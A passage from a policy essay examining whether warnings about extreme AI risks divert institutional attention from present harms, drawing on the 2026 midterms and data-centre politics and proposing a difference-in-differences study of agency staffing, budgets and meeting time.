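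Politicians had anticipated some of this. According to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's 2025 governor's race after arguing that data centres should pay their "fair share" for electricity, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, promised to tax data centres more. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports from an AP-NORC poll that concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the year before the election.

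Polls differ on how much AI mattered to the result. The polling firm Cygnal found only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half. These results are compatible because a voter can care about a nearby data centre and still put the economy first, as about four in ten did in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

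The elections are good evidence that the public can worry about present harms while extreme risks are in the news. They may also support the view that worries about AI reinforce each other. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other dangers made people more anxious about the technology. But nobody knows how Americans would have voted without a year of alarming news about AI, so the elections can't show the size or direction of the effect of that news.

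As in the message test, the present harms that moved voters threatened their income, neighbourhood or children. Some people in focus groups feared that data centres would increase surveillance, but discrimination was not a major theme. These voters would have been unlikely to punish an official for dropping work on biased hiring software, with or without talk of extinction.

### Why public opinion can't settle the question

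An institution's agenda can depart far from public concern, as happened with AI's environmental harms. In 2026 Bengio dropped the subject from the Report, and the UN panel barely covered it. That November, Americans voted against data centres in almost every place where they had the chance. A survey that autumn would have found no sign that the public had been distracted from these harms, but it would not have indicated what either document covered.

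A participant in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could report more worry about two risks at once, but working time is limited. A team that spends six days a month on tests for dangerous capabilities has six fewer days for other work, unless it hires more people. If an agency stops recruiting specialists in discrimination, the loss of expertise may appear only after several years, when the last of them retires.

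Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research showing that institutions and elites largely determine policy on issues the public ranks low. In their own surveys in five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Public opinion is therefore a particularly poor guide to AI policy, except on subjects where voters have recently forced policymakers to act, such as data centres.

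Most of the studies weaken the claim that talk of extinction makes ordinary people care less about present harms, but none tests whether such talk changes how officials spend their time and money.

### A study that could settle it

A better study would examine AI agencies, regulators and public research funders over several years, starting before 2023. It would count what each one spent on every type of risk, in three forms:

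- **Staff:** full-time posts, taken from organisation charts and job advertisements.
- **Money:** budgets, contracts and grants, including grants that the funder rejected.
- **Meeting time:** hours on each subject, taken from agendas, minutes and officials' calendars.

The researchers would need one set of categories for all these records. The 14 categories of harm from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues would be a good start, with weapons and loss of control added if necessary. People should do most of the sorting, because in the study by Allaham and colleagues, two human coders agreed almost perfectly, while GPT-4o was much less reliable on the same examples.

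The study would then compare agencies that adopted a safety-first framing, for example through a new name or remit, with similar agencies that did not. In this invented example, agency A adopts the framing and agency B does not:

| Staff working on | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 20 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Extreme risks | 5 | 15 | 5 | 6 |

Agency A loses four posts on present harms. Agency B loses one without adopting the framing, perhaps because of a general budget cut, so A would probably have lost one anyway. The estimated effect of the framing is the difference between the two changes:

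(16 − 20) − (19 − 20) = −3 posts

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that agencies A and B would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted the framing. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the two agencies changed in similar ways in earlier years. A minister who dislikes work on discrimination may choose a safety-first remit to end that work without openly opposing it, and the study would then wrongly attribute the effect of the minister's views to the framing. Comparing two agencies under the same government would help, though ministers can treat one agency differently from another.

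The researchers should also find out where the three posts went. If agency A moved three discrimination specialists to a team on biological weapons, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. If the agency instead hired that team with new money, and the specialists went to an equality regulator that took over their work, the government as a whole would have lost nothing. The count therefore has to include other bodies that deal with the same harms.

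An experiment with officials could test the mechanism more directly. Researchers could give officials a briefing on AI risks, with a section on loss of control included for only some of them, and then ask each official to divide the same imaginary budget among several risks. A fixed budget would make officials choose between risks, whereas they could rate every risk highly. Officials may be more generous with imaginary money than with their own department's, so the experiment could complement the records but not replace them.

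Such studies are difficult mainly because few countries have an AI safety institute, most institutes are too new to have long records, and calendars and rejected grant applications are often confidential. But researchers could answer some questions from even one institution's files. For example, staff lists from the British AI Security Institute for 2023 to 2026 would show how many people worked on bias before the minister ruled out that focus, and what they did next.
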